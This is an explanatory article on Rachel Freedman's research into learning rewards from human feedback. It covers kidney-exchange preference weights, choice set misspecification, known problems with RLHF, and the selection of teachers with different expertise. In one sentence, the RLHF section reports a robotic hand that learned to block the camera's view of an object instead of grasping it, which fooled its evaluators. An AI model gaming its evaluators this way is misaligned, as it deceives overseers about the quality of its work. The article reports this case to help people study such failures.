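# Rachel Freedman on misspecified human feedback and social choice in RLHF

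## Freedman's path into the field and how machines learn from human choices

Rachel Freedman is an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who studies how AI systems learn goals from human feedback. Designers can rarely write down in full what they want a system to do. In reward learning, they instead collect people's judgements and use them to estimate a reward function, which gives each outcome a number for how good it is. The estimate depends on assumptions about the people who gave the judgements, such as how often they make mistakes. Much of Freedman's research examines what goes wrong when those assumptions are false, known as misspecification, and how a better model of the people could help.

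Freedman studied at Duke University from 2013 to 2017, in a self-designed major called "Artificial Intelligence Systems", and spent one of those years at Oxford as a visiting student. In 2016 she joined Duke's Moral AI group, where, according to her website, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer supervised her work on kidney exchange. Her CV then lists two years in London writing software for financial institutions at Galatea Associates. In 2019 she began a doctorate at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) under Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In late 2024 she received a fellowship for doctoral students in cooperative AI, according to CHAI's *Rachel Freedman selected as inaugural Cooperative AI Fellow* (2024). The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2025 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* reports 177 applications for the first cohort.

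Freedman's CV gave 2025 as the expected date of her PhD, but the degree seems to have taken longer. Her website still listed her as a PhD student in March 2026, as did CHAI's *Our People* page in September, though some other entries there look out of date. *Ph.D. Dissertations* (2026), a June list of that year's Berkeley theses, does not include her. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026), published in May, also lists her affiliation as Berkeley. She was most likely still a doctoral student in autumn 2026.

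### Matching kidneys

Freedman's Duke thesis grew into a journal article, *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020), which shows on a small scale how a computer can learn from human comparisons. The article addresses a problem that hospitals already use algorithms to solve. Some patients who need a kidney have a friend or relative willing to give one, but the kidney is medically incompatible. An exchange pools these patient-donor pairs and looks for swaps. If the donor in pair 1 suits the patient in pair 2, and the donor in pair 2 suits the patient in pair 1, both patients can have a transplant. Longer loops work the same way, with each patient receiving a kidney from the pair before. Exchanges usually limit these loops, called cycles, to two, three or four pairs, because surgeons must perform all the transplants at once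 so that no donor can back out after their own patient has received a kidney.

A matching is a set of cycles that do not overlap, since no donor gives more than one kidney. Many exchanges also use chains, which start with a donor who has no patient of their own. Finding the best matching is computationally hard once cycles of three or more are allowed, and exchanges do it with integer programming, a standard optimisation technique.

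Often several matchings give the maximum number of transplants. Suppose one pair has a patient of blood type A and a donor of type B, while two other pairs each have a patient of type B and a donor of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others, so two patients get kidneys either way and one B patient is left out. Without further instruction, which B patient that is depends on details of the software. Real exchanges set numerical priorities, but Freedman and colleagues object that committees often choose the numbers in an opaque and ad hoc way. They proposed learning them from the public instead.

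The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to name four patient attributes that an allocation policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not to. Age was named 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore. The figures were 53 and 5 for health that people see as under a patient's control, such as diet and drug use, and 44 and 9 for general health unrelated to the kidneys. Whether the patient had dependents came fourth, at 18 and 5, and the researchers kept only the top three. They acknowledge that using age as the survey's example of an attribute probably inflated its lead.

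Letting participants supply the list was a deliberate compromise. A programmer who builds in a complete moral theory must first choose one, and ethicists disagree about which is right. A system that learns purely from examples may pick up prejudices its teachers would disown. Because the patient descriptions include only attributes that people consider relevant, they leave out race, although the researchers concede that subtler forms of bias could still get through.

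Each attribute then had two possible values: 30 or 70 years old; one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis; and skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem. That makes eight patient profiles and 28 possible pairs. In a new group of 289 people, each person judged all 28 pairs, deciding which of the two fictional patients should get a single kidney, for a total of 8,092 comparisons.

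| Patient profile | Share of its comparisons won | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 30, rare drinking, healthy | 94.0% | 1.000 |
| 30, rare drinking, skin cancer in remission | 76.8% | 0.236 |
| 30, frequent drinking, healthy | about 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, rare drinking, healthy | 56.1% | 0.070 |
| 30, frequent drinking, skin cancer in remission | 43.5% | 0.036 |
| 70, rare drinking, skin cancer in remission | 36.3% | 0.024 |
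| 70, frequent drinking, healthy | 23.6% | 0.011 |
| 70, frequent drinking, skin cancer in remission | 6.4% | 0.003 |

The weights come from the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches. Every profile *i* gets a positive score *p*, and the probability that a person picks *i* over *j* is

P(i over j) = p(i) / (p(i) + p(j))

The researchers fit the model by finding the eight scores that make the 8,092 recorded answers most probable. Only the ratios between scores matter, so they set the top score to 1. With these scores, a randomly chosen participant would prefer the young, healthy, rarely drinking patient to one who differs only in having skin cancer in remission about 81% of the time, since 1 / (1 + 0.236) ≈ 0.81.

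A weight more than four times as large reflects how reliably people picked one patient over the other. As the authors point out, it does not imply that saving the first patient is four times as important. Someone who finds the healthier patient only slightly more deserving, but always chooses that patient, pushes the weights apart just as much as someone who feels strongly about it.

Partly for that reason, the adapted algorithm uses the weights only to break ties. It first finds the largest number of patients it can match, without using their profiles. It then solves the problem again, maximising the total weight of the recipients while requiring at least that many matches. A highly weighted patient can therefore never displace two others. Participants had only compared one patient with another, and Freedman and colleagues thought it inappropriate to infer from their answers how to trade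 one life against several.

The team ran 20 simulations of five years of daily matching. Both the standard and the adapted algorithm matched about 61.7% of pairs. The standard algorithm matched every profile at roughly the same rate, whereas the adapted one matched the most favoured profile nearly twice as often as the least favoured. Almost all of the change affected pairs that are hard to match because the patient has blood type O or the donor has type AB. Other pairs usually had enough potential partners that the tie-breaking made little difference.

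The team then replaced the fitted weights with nearly equal ones, running from 1 down to 0.993 in the same order, and the results barely changed. The outcome therefore depended mostly on the order of the profiles and very little on the exact weights. This is reassuring for anyone who doubts that a survey can measure the value of a patient precisely, but it may not apply to other uses of learned rewards, because the weights in this study only decided between matchings of equal size. The size of the gaps between weights would matter a great deal in a system that must weigh a small chance of a large benefit against a smaller but safe one.

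Freedman and colleagues call the study a proof of concept and advise against using its weights in a real exchange. Online workers may not represent the public, and two values for age are too few. People making these judgements should first hear from experts, for example about the prognosis for someone with skin cancer in remission. Patients, donors and surgeons would also need a say.

### Letting people differ

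The study had another weakness, which Freedman took up alone in the same year. Using one set of weights treats 289 people as if they were one person who chose somewhat inconsistently. When an algorithm uses those weights to break a tie between two healthy 30-year-olds, it always chooses the one who rarely drinks over the one who drinks heavily, although some participants chose the heavy drinker.

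In *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange*, Freedman (2020) therefore estimated a distribution of preferences from the same survey. The method comes from economics, where Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes developed it to study demand for cars. Each person has their own weights for youth, rare drinking and good health. These weights follow a normal distribution across the population, and the model estimates its mean and spread. Because the fitting procedure considers each respondent's answers together, repeatedly favouring the older patient counts as evidence of different preferences, whereas the pooled model could only treat those choices as errors.

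Whenever a new pair enters the simulated exchange, the algorithm draws one set of personal weights at random from the distribution and uses it to value each transplant that the pair's donor could provide. The weights represent the views of a member of the surveyed population, not the donor's. The algorithm still puts the number of transplants first, but patients with an unpopular profile now win some ties because some of the sampled weights favour them.

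Freedman judged the result by a new measure, the rank of the recipient's profile, from 1 (best) to 8 (worst), in the sampled ordering attached to each donation. Over 50 simulated runs, the median rank was 3.24 for the new method, 3.66 for the single set of weights and 4.06 for the algorithm that ignores profiles. All three matched about 62% of patients. Under the single set of weights, patients with the most popular profile almost always received a kidney. Sampling moved the match rates for all profiles back toward equality.

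The new algorithm does better, but the test favours it. The algorithm maximises values drawn from the sampled preferences and is then scored against those same preferences, so it would have been surprising if another method had won. The comparison does show how much is lost by pretending that everyone agrees, which in this setting is about four tenths of a place in a ranking of eight. No simulation can settle whether a patient's chances ought to depend on a random draw of somebody's moral outlook.

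### From comparisons to RLHF

Most reward learning uses the same model of choice in a slightly different notation. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, gives it in the usual form, where R is the reward function and β, the rationality parameter, sets how noisy the chooser is:

P(i over j) = exp(βR(i)) / (exp(βR(i)) + exp(βR(j)))

A person who chooses in this way is Boltzmann-rational. They choose better options more often, and more reliably when the gap in value is large. Replacing exp(βR) with *p* gives the formula from the kidney study. With β at 1, the weights of 1 and 0.236 correspond to rewards about 1.44 apart, and the person chooses the better option 81% of the time. With the same gap and β at 2, they choose it about 95% of the time. At β = 0, they are equally likely to choose either option.

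Freedman accepts that the formula misses much of how people decide, and credits its success to correctly predicting that people err more when two options are close in value. But the formula uses only the product of β and the reward gap, so comparisons alone cannot distinguish a careful judge who sees a small difference from a careless judge who sees a large one. Researchers often fix β at 1, as Freedman does when fitting reward models in that paper.

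This formula is now, in Freedman's words, "the dominant model for safety finetuning large language models". The finetuning procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A person compares samples of an AI system's behaviour, such as two answers to the same question, and chooses the better one. Engineers use many such choices to fit a reward model, usually a neural network that can score answers nobody has judged. They then train the system to produce answers that score well. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) describes the same sequence, from comparisons to a reward function to a trained system. The learned numbers matter far more here than in the kidney exchange, where they could only break ties. Because RLHF trains the system to raise its scores, a mistaken assumption about the people who gave the feedback can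 affect the system's behaviour.

In a talk at Stanford, Freedman named three such assumptions as obstacles to safe RLHF, according to CHAI's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback and Active Teacher Selection (RLHF and ATS)* (2024). A system may be wrong about the choice set, meaning the options a person was choosing among. The kidney survey avoided this problem because every question showed exactly two patients, but a system that learns by watching people act isn't given a list of their options. Feedback also comes from people with unequal knowledge, which Freedman calls the expertise problem. The survey's participants had to weigh skin cancer against heavy drinking whether or not they knew anything about either. People also want different things, so the designer would have to combine their preferences even if every judge were perfectly informed and consistent.

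## When the system is wrong about what a person could have chosen

What a choice reveals about someone's values depends on what else they could have chosen. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, illustrate this with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells an expensive pack in flashy packaging and a cheaper, plainer pack with more peanuts. The shopper would prefer the cheaper pack but buys the flashy one because it is the only one they notice. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both packs will conclude that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

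The robot reaches this conclusion by Bayesian inference. It starts with a probability for each reward function R that the shopper might have. After observing a choice c, it multiplies that probability by the chance that a Boltzmann-rational person with reward function R would pick c from the choice set C:

P(R given c and C) ∝ P(R) × exp(βR(c)) / Σ exp(βR(c′))

The sum covers every option c′ in C, and the symbol ∝ means that the robot rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Options that the person rejected appear only in the sum, so a mistake about the choice set affects the result through the sum. The formula belongs to the reward-rational choice framework, which treats comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set. Researchers still use it, for example in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026).

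An example shows how large the error can be. Suppose β is 1 and the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely: the shopper likes flashy packs, or the shopper likes plain ones. Under each hypothesis, the favoured pack is worth 2 and the other 0. If the shopper saw both packs, someone who likes flashy packs would buy the flashy one with probability e² / (e² + 1) ≈ 0.88, and someone who likes plain packs would buy it with probability 0.12. The purchase of a flashy pack therefore raises the robot's belief that the shopper likes flashy packs from 50% to 88%. If the shopper saw only the flashy pack, both kinds of shopper would be certain to buy it, so the purchase is no evidence either way and the belief should stay at 50%.

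More data makes the error worse. If the shopper buys the same pack on three trips and the robot treats each purchase as a separate comparison, its belief in the wrong hypothesis reaches 99.8%.

### Five kinds of mismatch

Freedman and colleagues distinguish the human choice set, the options the person really had, from the robot choice set, the options the robot assumes they had. If the person picks something outside the robot set, the robot can detect that its assumption is wrong and fall back on a safe default, so the study covers only mistakes that the robot cannot detect this way. It sorts these mistakes by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person had access to the best option in either set.

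| Class | Robot set compared with human set | Where the best option is | Mean regret | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Smaller, and wholly inside it | Both sets | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| A2 | Larger, and contains all of it | Both sets | -0.04 | 0.49 |
| A3 | Each has options the other lacks | Both sets | -0.001 | 0.60 |
| B2 | Larger, and contains all of it | Robot set only | 0.228 | 0.64 |
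| B3 | Each has options the other lacks | Robot set only | 2.059 | 6.38 |

The peanut case belongs to B2 because the robot set adds a pack that the shopper never saw and would have preferred. There is no B1 because a robot set inside the human set cannot contain an option the person lacked.

The regret figures come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids in which some squares contain lava. The robot starts in the top left corner and has up to 35 steps to reach a goal in the bottom right. The true reward depends on whether the robot reaches the goal, how much lava it crosses and how long it takes. The robot is given the value of the goal but must learn the weights on lava and time from a path that a simulated person demonstrates.

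For each class and grid, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets, which gave 24 cases per class. They took the options from paths that would be optimal under at least one possible reward function. The simulated person always demonstrated the best path in the human set. The robot then learned from that path twice, once with the correct set and once with the wrong one, and acted on each result. Regret is the true reward it lost by using the wrong set. It can be negative, because a wrong assumption sometimes moves the robot's estimate closer to the true reward function.

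Median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes did not change how well the robot performed. The averages differ mainly because of a few very bad cases in B3. The worst had a regret of 24.7 and accounts for half of the B3 average. Without it, the B3 average would be about 1.07, still well above the B2 average.

The worst errors arise when the person has only bad options. In one B3 example, the person could choose between two poor paths and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other path in the robot set was shorter and crossed even less lava, so the person seemed to have picked the longest and most lava-filled path available. The robot concluded that they wanted more of both. In a matching B2 example, the robot set also included the path the person had rejected. The robot correctly learned that the person disliked lava, but it still concluded that they liked long journeys.

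The researchers also tested a more realistic mistake on a fifth grid. People may take "goal" to mean the end of the route, so the simulated person considered only paths that ended at the goal. The robot assumed the person could also have chosen a path that avoided the lava but ended elsewhere. The person's best path was long and crossed lava, and the robot concluded that the person had deliberately rejected the lava-free one. Regret was 0.666, nearly three times the B2 average.

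### Why some errors cancel out

The averages for A1 and A2 are equal and opposite, and the average for A3 is almost zero. Freedman and colleagues prove a theorem that explains this. Suppose a person would pick the same option from either of two choice sets, X and Y, and a robot earns 10 if it interprets this choice using X and 7 if it uses Y. Regret is 10 − 7 = 3 when X is the true set and the robot assumes Y, and 7 − 10 = −3 when the sets are swapped. If these two situations are equally likely, the average is zero. The same holds for every such pair, so expected regret is zero overall.

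The proof depends on the assumption that the person would make the same choice from either set. This keeps the evidence fixed, so swapping the sets changes only how the robot interprets it. The assumption holds in the three A classes because both sets contain the best option and the simulated person always takes it. It fails for the peanuts because the shopper would have bought the cheaper pack if they had seen it. It can also fail for a Boltzmann-rational person, who sometimes picks the second-best option. The robot's formula assumes this kind of person, although the simulated person never errs.

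The theorem also assumes that, for any two sets of options, the person is as likely to have the first while the system assumes the second as the reverse. This is easy to arrange in a simulation, but real mistakes may run mostly in one direction. If people tend to overlook options and designers tend to assume that people saw everything, there will be few opposite errors to balance the harmful ones.

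### Is it safer to assume more options?

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring on the side of a large robot set, on the grounds that this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. The benefit of A2 is very weak evidence for this suggestion. The average is -0.04 across 24 cases, with a standard deviation of 0.49. That gives a standard error of about 0.10, so the average is indistinguishable from zero.

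Avoiding B3 is a better reason to enlarge the robot set, but doing so cannot turn a B3 case into an A2 case, because it doesn't give the person access to the best option. At most it produces B2, by adding the options the person actually had to the robot set. It can also do harm by turning A2 into B2, if it adds a better option that the person never had.

The peanut case shows this harm. A robot set containing only the flashy pack would have been correct, and adding the plain pack caused the whole error. Of the two packs in the robot set, the shopper bought the one they would have liked less, so the robot's belief moved directly away from the truth. This is an exception to the paper's claim that the person's choice can be the worst option in the robot set only in B3. The argument for that claim depends on the person having had more than one option, and the shopper had only one. The goal mistake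 on the fifth grid also came from a robot set that was too large.

In some other settings, one direction of error is reliably safer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes work by Smitha Milli and Dragan in which a system that wrongly assumes a person is deliberately teaching always does worse than one that wrongly assumes the person is simply doing a task. For choice sets, it may be more promising to have the robot remain uncertain about which options the person had. With the illustrative numbers above, a robot that thought it equally likely that the shopper had seen one pack or both would end at 63% instead of 88%. Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check its assumed set with the person.

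### Wrong models of people in RLHF

Three years later, Freedman and 31 co-authors surveyed what can go wrong with RLHF as a whole. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) groups most of the problems by the three stages of the method: collecting feedback, fitting the reward model and training the policy, which is the system's rule for choosing what to do. A smaller group covers problems that arise from training the reward model and the policy together.

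The survey calls a problem tractable if better methods could reasonably address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. It classes 10 of the 23 problems as fundamental, including four of the five that concern the reward model. The authors admit that the distinction is not sharp, and they do not always apply it consistently. They class evaluators' careless mistakes as tractable, although nobody can eliminate them. They class the difficulty of capturing one person's values in a reward function as fundamental, although they say that better modelling can reduce it.

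In the survey, choice set misspecification is a problem with labels. If a fixed list of labels lacks the right one, a person may choose with an unlisted option in mind, and the system will misinterpret their answer. In the peanut case, by contrast, the person considered fewer options than the system assumed.

Comparisons show both options, but people can still overlook what makes one of them good. In an example from a survey by Casper and colleagues, evaluators always value action A at 1. They value action B at 10 in 40% of cases, but in the other 60% they overlook its merits and value it at 0. They usually prefer A, even though their scores for B average 4. The survey also describes a robotic hand that learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of grasping it, because evaluators watching a flat image could not tell the difference.

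An appendix to the survey proposes a fuller model of feedback. In the standard model, a single person's answer depends on the sample of behaviour and random noise. The fuller model includes many people, allows the context to affect their answers and separates the sample from what the evaluator can see of it. It can therefore represent the shopper who misses a pack, but the survey leaves building such factors into training to later work.

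### How accurate the model must be

No model of human choice will be perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause large errors in the learned reward. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality harmed reward learning far more than the irrationality itself did. One of their simulated people looks only a few steps ahead and heads for a nearby reward because a better one is too far away to notice. The Boltzmann model wrongly implies that the nearby reward must be almost as good as the distant one, which is the same kind of mistake as in the peanut example.

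Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that an arbitrarily small error in the assumed model of a person can make the inferred reward function badly wrong. They showed that such a person can be constructed for any set of observed behaviour in a task with continuous actions. The construction is contrived, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

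They also proved a more hopeful result, which assumes that behaviour is strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that an action cannot become less likely and then more likely again as a parameter rises. Under this assumption, the expected squared error in the learned parameters is at most a constant times the average gap between real and assumed behaviour, so a more accurate model of behaviour lowers the limit on the error. In a talk, *Optimized Misalignment*, Dragan called the Boltzmann model "completely wrong" but potentially useful, and said that log-concavity "probably is not true of human behavior, but almost".

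Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, are less optimistic. They object that two reward functions can have similar parameters and still be very different in practice, so they compare reward functions by the worst regret that could result. By this standard, the usual models tolerate some errors, but a slight mistake about how much a person discounts future rewards, or about how the world responds to actions, can cause a very large error in the inferred reward.

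These worst-case results rule out a general guarantee, but they do not show that small errors are usually ruinous, and Hong and colleagues found no such effect in experiments with simulated biases and real human data. The peanut case is less reassuring because the error in the model is large. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) notes that, even with unlimited data, the Boltzmann assumption guarantees the right policies only if people choose the best action most often. A shopper who never notices the cheaper pack never chooses it, so the guarantee does not apply.

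### Differences that people do not notice

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) applies the same concern to the comparisons used in RLHF. Xing points out that people may split almost evenly between two answers even when one is much better, because they can miss a difference such as a subtle factual error. The standard model would treat those answers as about equally good. In Xing's model, the true difference in value counts only in proportion to the attention people give it, and a separate term captures their default leanings. The peanut shopper would be an extreme case, giving the difference no attention and leaning strongly towards the flashy pack by default.

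Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people are right about every pair. Xing gives an example with three items, where A is best and C is worst. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but they prefer B to C 88% of the time because C's faults are obvious beside B. No single set of scores fits these figures, since any scores that put A above B would also have A beat C more often than B does. The standard method chooses the scores that fit best, and B's large margin over C puts B above A. Collecting more of the same votes would not correct the ranking.

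Xing looked for such inconsistencies in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models. The inconsistencies made up 4.2% of the variation in the results, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The effect is statistically clear but small, and it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling the votes of people who disagree. Response times may help to separate these explanations. In a visual task with 25 participants, people took an average of 2.2 seconds to choose when the options were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the gap between them was largest. A single choice gives little information about the size of that gap.

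Other studies suggest that people may not firmly hold the preferences they report. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, asked 50 people to choose between AI answers, then secretly presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of the swaps. They could no longer see the two answers side by side, so this doesn't prove that their original choices were arbitrary. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The remaining annotators were more consistent but not necessarily right.

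Bad labels are also easy to miss. When Wu reversed 10% of the labels in a training set at random, the reward model's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Reversing about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for preferred and rejected answers, although a larger model needed twice as many reversed labels to show the same effect.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) try to correct for unreliable answers by varying β between comparisons. A language model estimates how likely it is that a known bias affected the person's answer, and comparisons where bias is likely get a β close to 0. In the peanut example, a β of 0 would leave the robot's belief at 50%, where it should be.

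The researchers tested this on simulated annotators who gave the biased answer three times out of four. With β fixed at 1, the trained model chose the correct answer 1.8% of the time. With a varying β, it did so 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before this training. Correct answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge detected with over 85% accuracy, but by no more than 1 point for the four that it detected less than 55% of the time.

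Horter and colleagues acknowledge that it may be paternalistic to let a language model discount what people say they want. Their test questions had answers that the researchers could treat as correct, but many questions about people's preferences do not. A shopper who likes flashy packaging makes the same purchase as one who overlooked the cheaper pack, and a judge who sees only the purchase cannot tell them apart.

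## Learning from several teachers and deciding when to ask them

A robot that can question the shopper does not have to guess their preferences from one purchase. But questions take people's time, so the robot has to decide which ones are worth asking. *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (Shah, Freire and colleagues, 2020), which Freedman co-wrote, argues that a system can choose its questions well only if it treats learning and acting as a single problem.

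The paper uses an older model, the assistance game. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same environment and share a reward function that only the person knows. The assistant learns about the function from what the person does and tries to earn as much reward as possible under it. Asking a question is another possible action, worth taking if the answer is likely to improve later actions.

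Rohin Shah, the lead author, gave an example from the paper in a 2022 interview on the podcast TalkRL. A robot has to bake a pie for Alice, who can't be reached at the office, and it does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. The crust is the same for all three, so the robot can make it, ask Alice about the filling when she comes home, and then finish the pie. A system that first learns a reward function and then acts on it cannot form this plan, because it stops learning before it starts baking.

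By the same reasoning, the robot can avoid asking Alice pointless questions. A household robot that aimed only to learn her reward function would have reason to ask where she would hide if aliens from Mars landed. A robot that plans its learning and actions together can leave that question until a landing looks likely. It can also learn without asking, for example by fetching a mixing bowl when it sees Alice gathering ingredients. Shah added that the contrast is about how the finished system behaves, and that designers could use human feedback to train either kind.

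These benefits assume a perfect assistant, and Shah said the paper does not consider how to build one. In their 2026 paper on teacher selection, Freedman and colleagues describe assistance games in general as "functionally intractable". The problem becomes easier if the designer treats the person's behaviour as fixed. The assistant then faces a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single decision-maker acts without seeing everything that matters. Laidlaw and colleagues credit this step to the 2020 paper. POMDPs are still hard to solve, and the assistant needs an accurate model of the person.

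Laidlaw and colleagues made progress on both difficulties in a version of the game Minecraft, where an assistant helps a player build a house without seeing the plan. There were more than 10^400 possible plans, compared with fewer than 20 goals in earlier work. Their assistant built 27% of the house and cut a simulated player's building actions from 200 to 158. An approximately Boltzmann-rational model predicted real players' actions poorly, so the team trained a later version of the assistant with a model that combined planning with imitation of recorded play. Real players rated this version 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 4.0 for an expert human. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that repeat over many rounds.

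### Teachers with different expertise

The assistance games above involve one person, whereas RLHF collects feedback from many. Freedman and colleagues point out that three influential RLHF papers modelled a single teacher even though their annotators and researchers disagreed 23% to 37% of the time.

Teachers sometimes disagree because they know about different things. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, represent this by giving each teacher a function β(x, y) that sets how reliably they compare behaviours x and y. The same person can therefore be nearly perfect on one pair and close to random on another. The learning system is not given these functions, so it has to estimate which teachers are reliable on which questions while learning the reward function.

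The researchers tested the problem on PEBBLE, then a leading RLHF algorithm, in two simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. Four artificial teachers each specialised in one region of behaviour. Every region had a teacher reliable enough to train the system almost perfectly, but no teacher could reliably compare behaviours from different regions.

| Choice of teacher | Choice of question | Pole balancing | Walking |
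|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Reward models disagree | 396 ± 338 | 259 ± 186 |
| Highest β | Reward models disagree | 756 ± 334 | 890 ± 95 |
| Highest β | Similar behaviours | 580 ± 262 | 950 ± 21 |
| Highest β | Mix of both | 794 ± 196 | 939 ± 71 |

The figures are average final rewards and standard deviations over five runs. Asking the best teacher for each question clearly helped with walking. The gain in pole balancing is less certain, because the difference of 360 is only about 1.7 standard errors. The method for choosing questions had much less effect than the choice of teacher.

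The successful method uses each teacher's true β for the question, which no real system could access. The experiment therefore shows how much a system might gain from knowing who the experts are, but not how it could identify them. Daniels-Koch and Freedman acknowledge this and offer their code as a test for future methods.

### Why a noisier teacher can be more informative

Even with every β known, the most reliable teacher is not always the best one to ask. Barnett and colleagues showed that a teacher's mistakes carry information that a perfect teacher's answers lack. The Boltzmann formula gives these chances of choosing the better of two options:

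| β | Gap in reward of 1 | Gap of 3 | Gap of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 50.7% | 51.7% |
| 1 | 73% | 95% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Suppose a system has established that A is better than B, and gives equal probability to a gap of 1 and a gap of 3. A teacher with a β of 50 will choose A in either case, so asking that teacher is pointless. A teacher with a β of 1 chooses B 27% of the time if the gap is 1 and 5% of the time if it is 3. If this teacher chooses B, the probability the system gives to the smaller gap rises from 50% to 85%. If the teacher chooses A, it falls to 43%.

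Barnett and colleagues turned this into a rule for choosing teachers. For each teacher, the system considers both possible answers, works out how wrong its updated beliefs would be on average, and asks the teacher with the lowest expected error. They tested the rule on a simulated restaurant recommender that had to learn how much weight to give cleanliness, spiciness and vegan food. The 21 teachers had β values evenly spaced from 0 to 4. The researchers ran 100 trials with different true weights, each with 100 questions about random pairs of restaurants. The system learned the weights more accurately with this rule than when it always asked the teacher with the highest β, always asked one with a β of 1, or chose at random.

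The best β fell as learning went on. At first it is unclear which restaurant is better, and a reliable teacher settles that quickly. Once the order is fairly certain, the system has to learn how much better one restaurant is than the other, and only a teacher who sometimes gets the order wrong can reveal that.

The useful teachers in this experiment get easy questions right and sometimes make mistakes on close ones, so the results are not a reason to recruit careless people. For example, two restaurants that differ by four points in spiciness, with a weight of 5, are 20 apart in reward. A teacher with a β of 0.2, the lowest in the test apart from 0, would choose the better one 98% of the time. The teachers' mistakes must also follow the Boltzmann formula. If they come from inattention, as in Xing's model, the system will mistake a large gap for a small one.

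### The hidden utility bandit

Barnett's system learns but never acts on what it learns, and it can ask questions without penalty. In *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, Freedman and colleagues add actions and a penalty for asking questions, and call the resulting problem a hidden utility bandit. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after slot machines, an agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and sees the reward it earns. In a hidden utility bandit, the arm produces an item, and the agent sees the item but not its reward, which the paper calls utility.

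At each step the agent can either pull an arm or ask a teacher to compare two randomly chosen items. Every arm has a fixed probability of producing each item, and every teacher has a β and a fee. The agent knows the βs and the fees, but has to learn the items' rewards and the arms' probabilities. It tries to maximise total reward minus fees, with later steps counting for less.

The paper's main example is a program that recommends AI conferences to a PhD student. The items are three types of paper, whose relevance to the student is 8 for applications, 5 for benchmarks and 1 for theory. The arms are conferences with different mixes of papers:

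| Conference | Applications | Benchmarks | Theory | Average relevance | If applications were worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 80% | 0% | 20% | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| ICML | 20% | 80% | 0% | 5.6 | 5.2 |
| AAAI | 20% | 20% | 60% | 3.2 | 2.8 |

The student prefers applications to benchmarks whether applications are worth 8 or 6, but the best conference is ICLR in the first case and ICML in the second. Knowing how the student ranks the paper types is therefore not enough to choose a conference. The program can also ask three professors, with βs of 0, 0.01 and 50. They charge nothing, but the student gets no recommendation on a day the program spends asking.

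Active teacher selection (ATS) first turns this into a POMDP. The items' rewards and the arms' odds are hidden and never change. The agent can pull an arm or ask a teacher. The item an arm produces is evidence about that arm's odds, and a teacher's answer is evidence about the rewards. The agent updates its probabilities after each observation.

ATS then chooses an action by tree search. It samples possible worlds, weighted by plausibility, and simulates many branches of what the agent might observe after each action and what it could do next. At the end of a branch, it assumes that the agent keeps pulling whichever arm then looks best. ATS takes the action with the highest estimated total reward, observes what happens and plans again. Its choices converge on the best possible ones as the amount of simulation grows without limit, but the paper gives no guarantee for a realistic amount.

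Treating the teachers' behaviour as fixed makes this feasible. In a full assistance game, a person might change their behaviour to teach the assistant, whereas these teachers only answer when asked.

### How much the baselines explain

The researchers ran every algorithm 25 times, for 1,000 steps each, on 20 versions of the conference problem. They compared ATS with random choice and with a fixed schedule meant to resemble ordinary RLHF. The schedule randomly mixes arm pulls with questions for the first 50, 100 or 200 steps, estimates the rewards, and then always picks the arm that looks best. ATS earned the most reward and estimated the papers' relevance most accurately.

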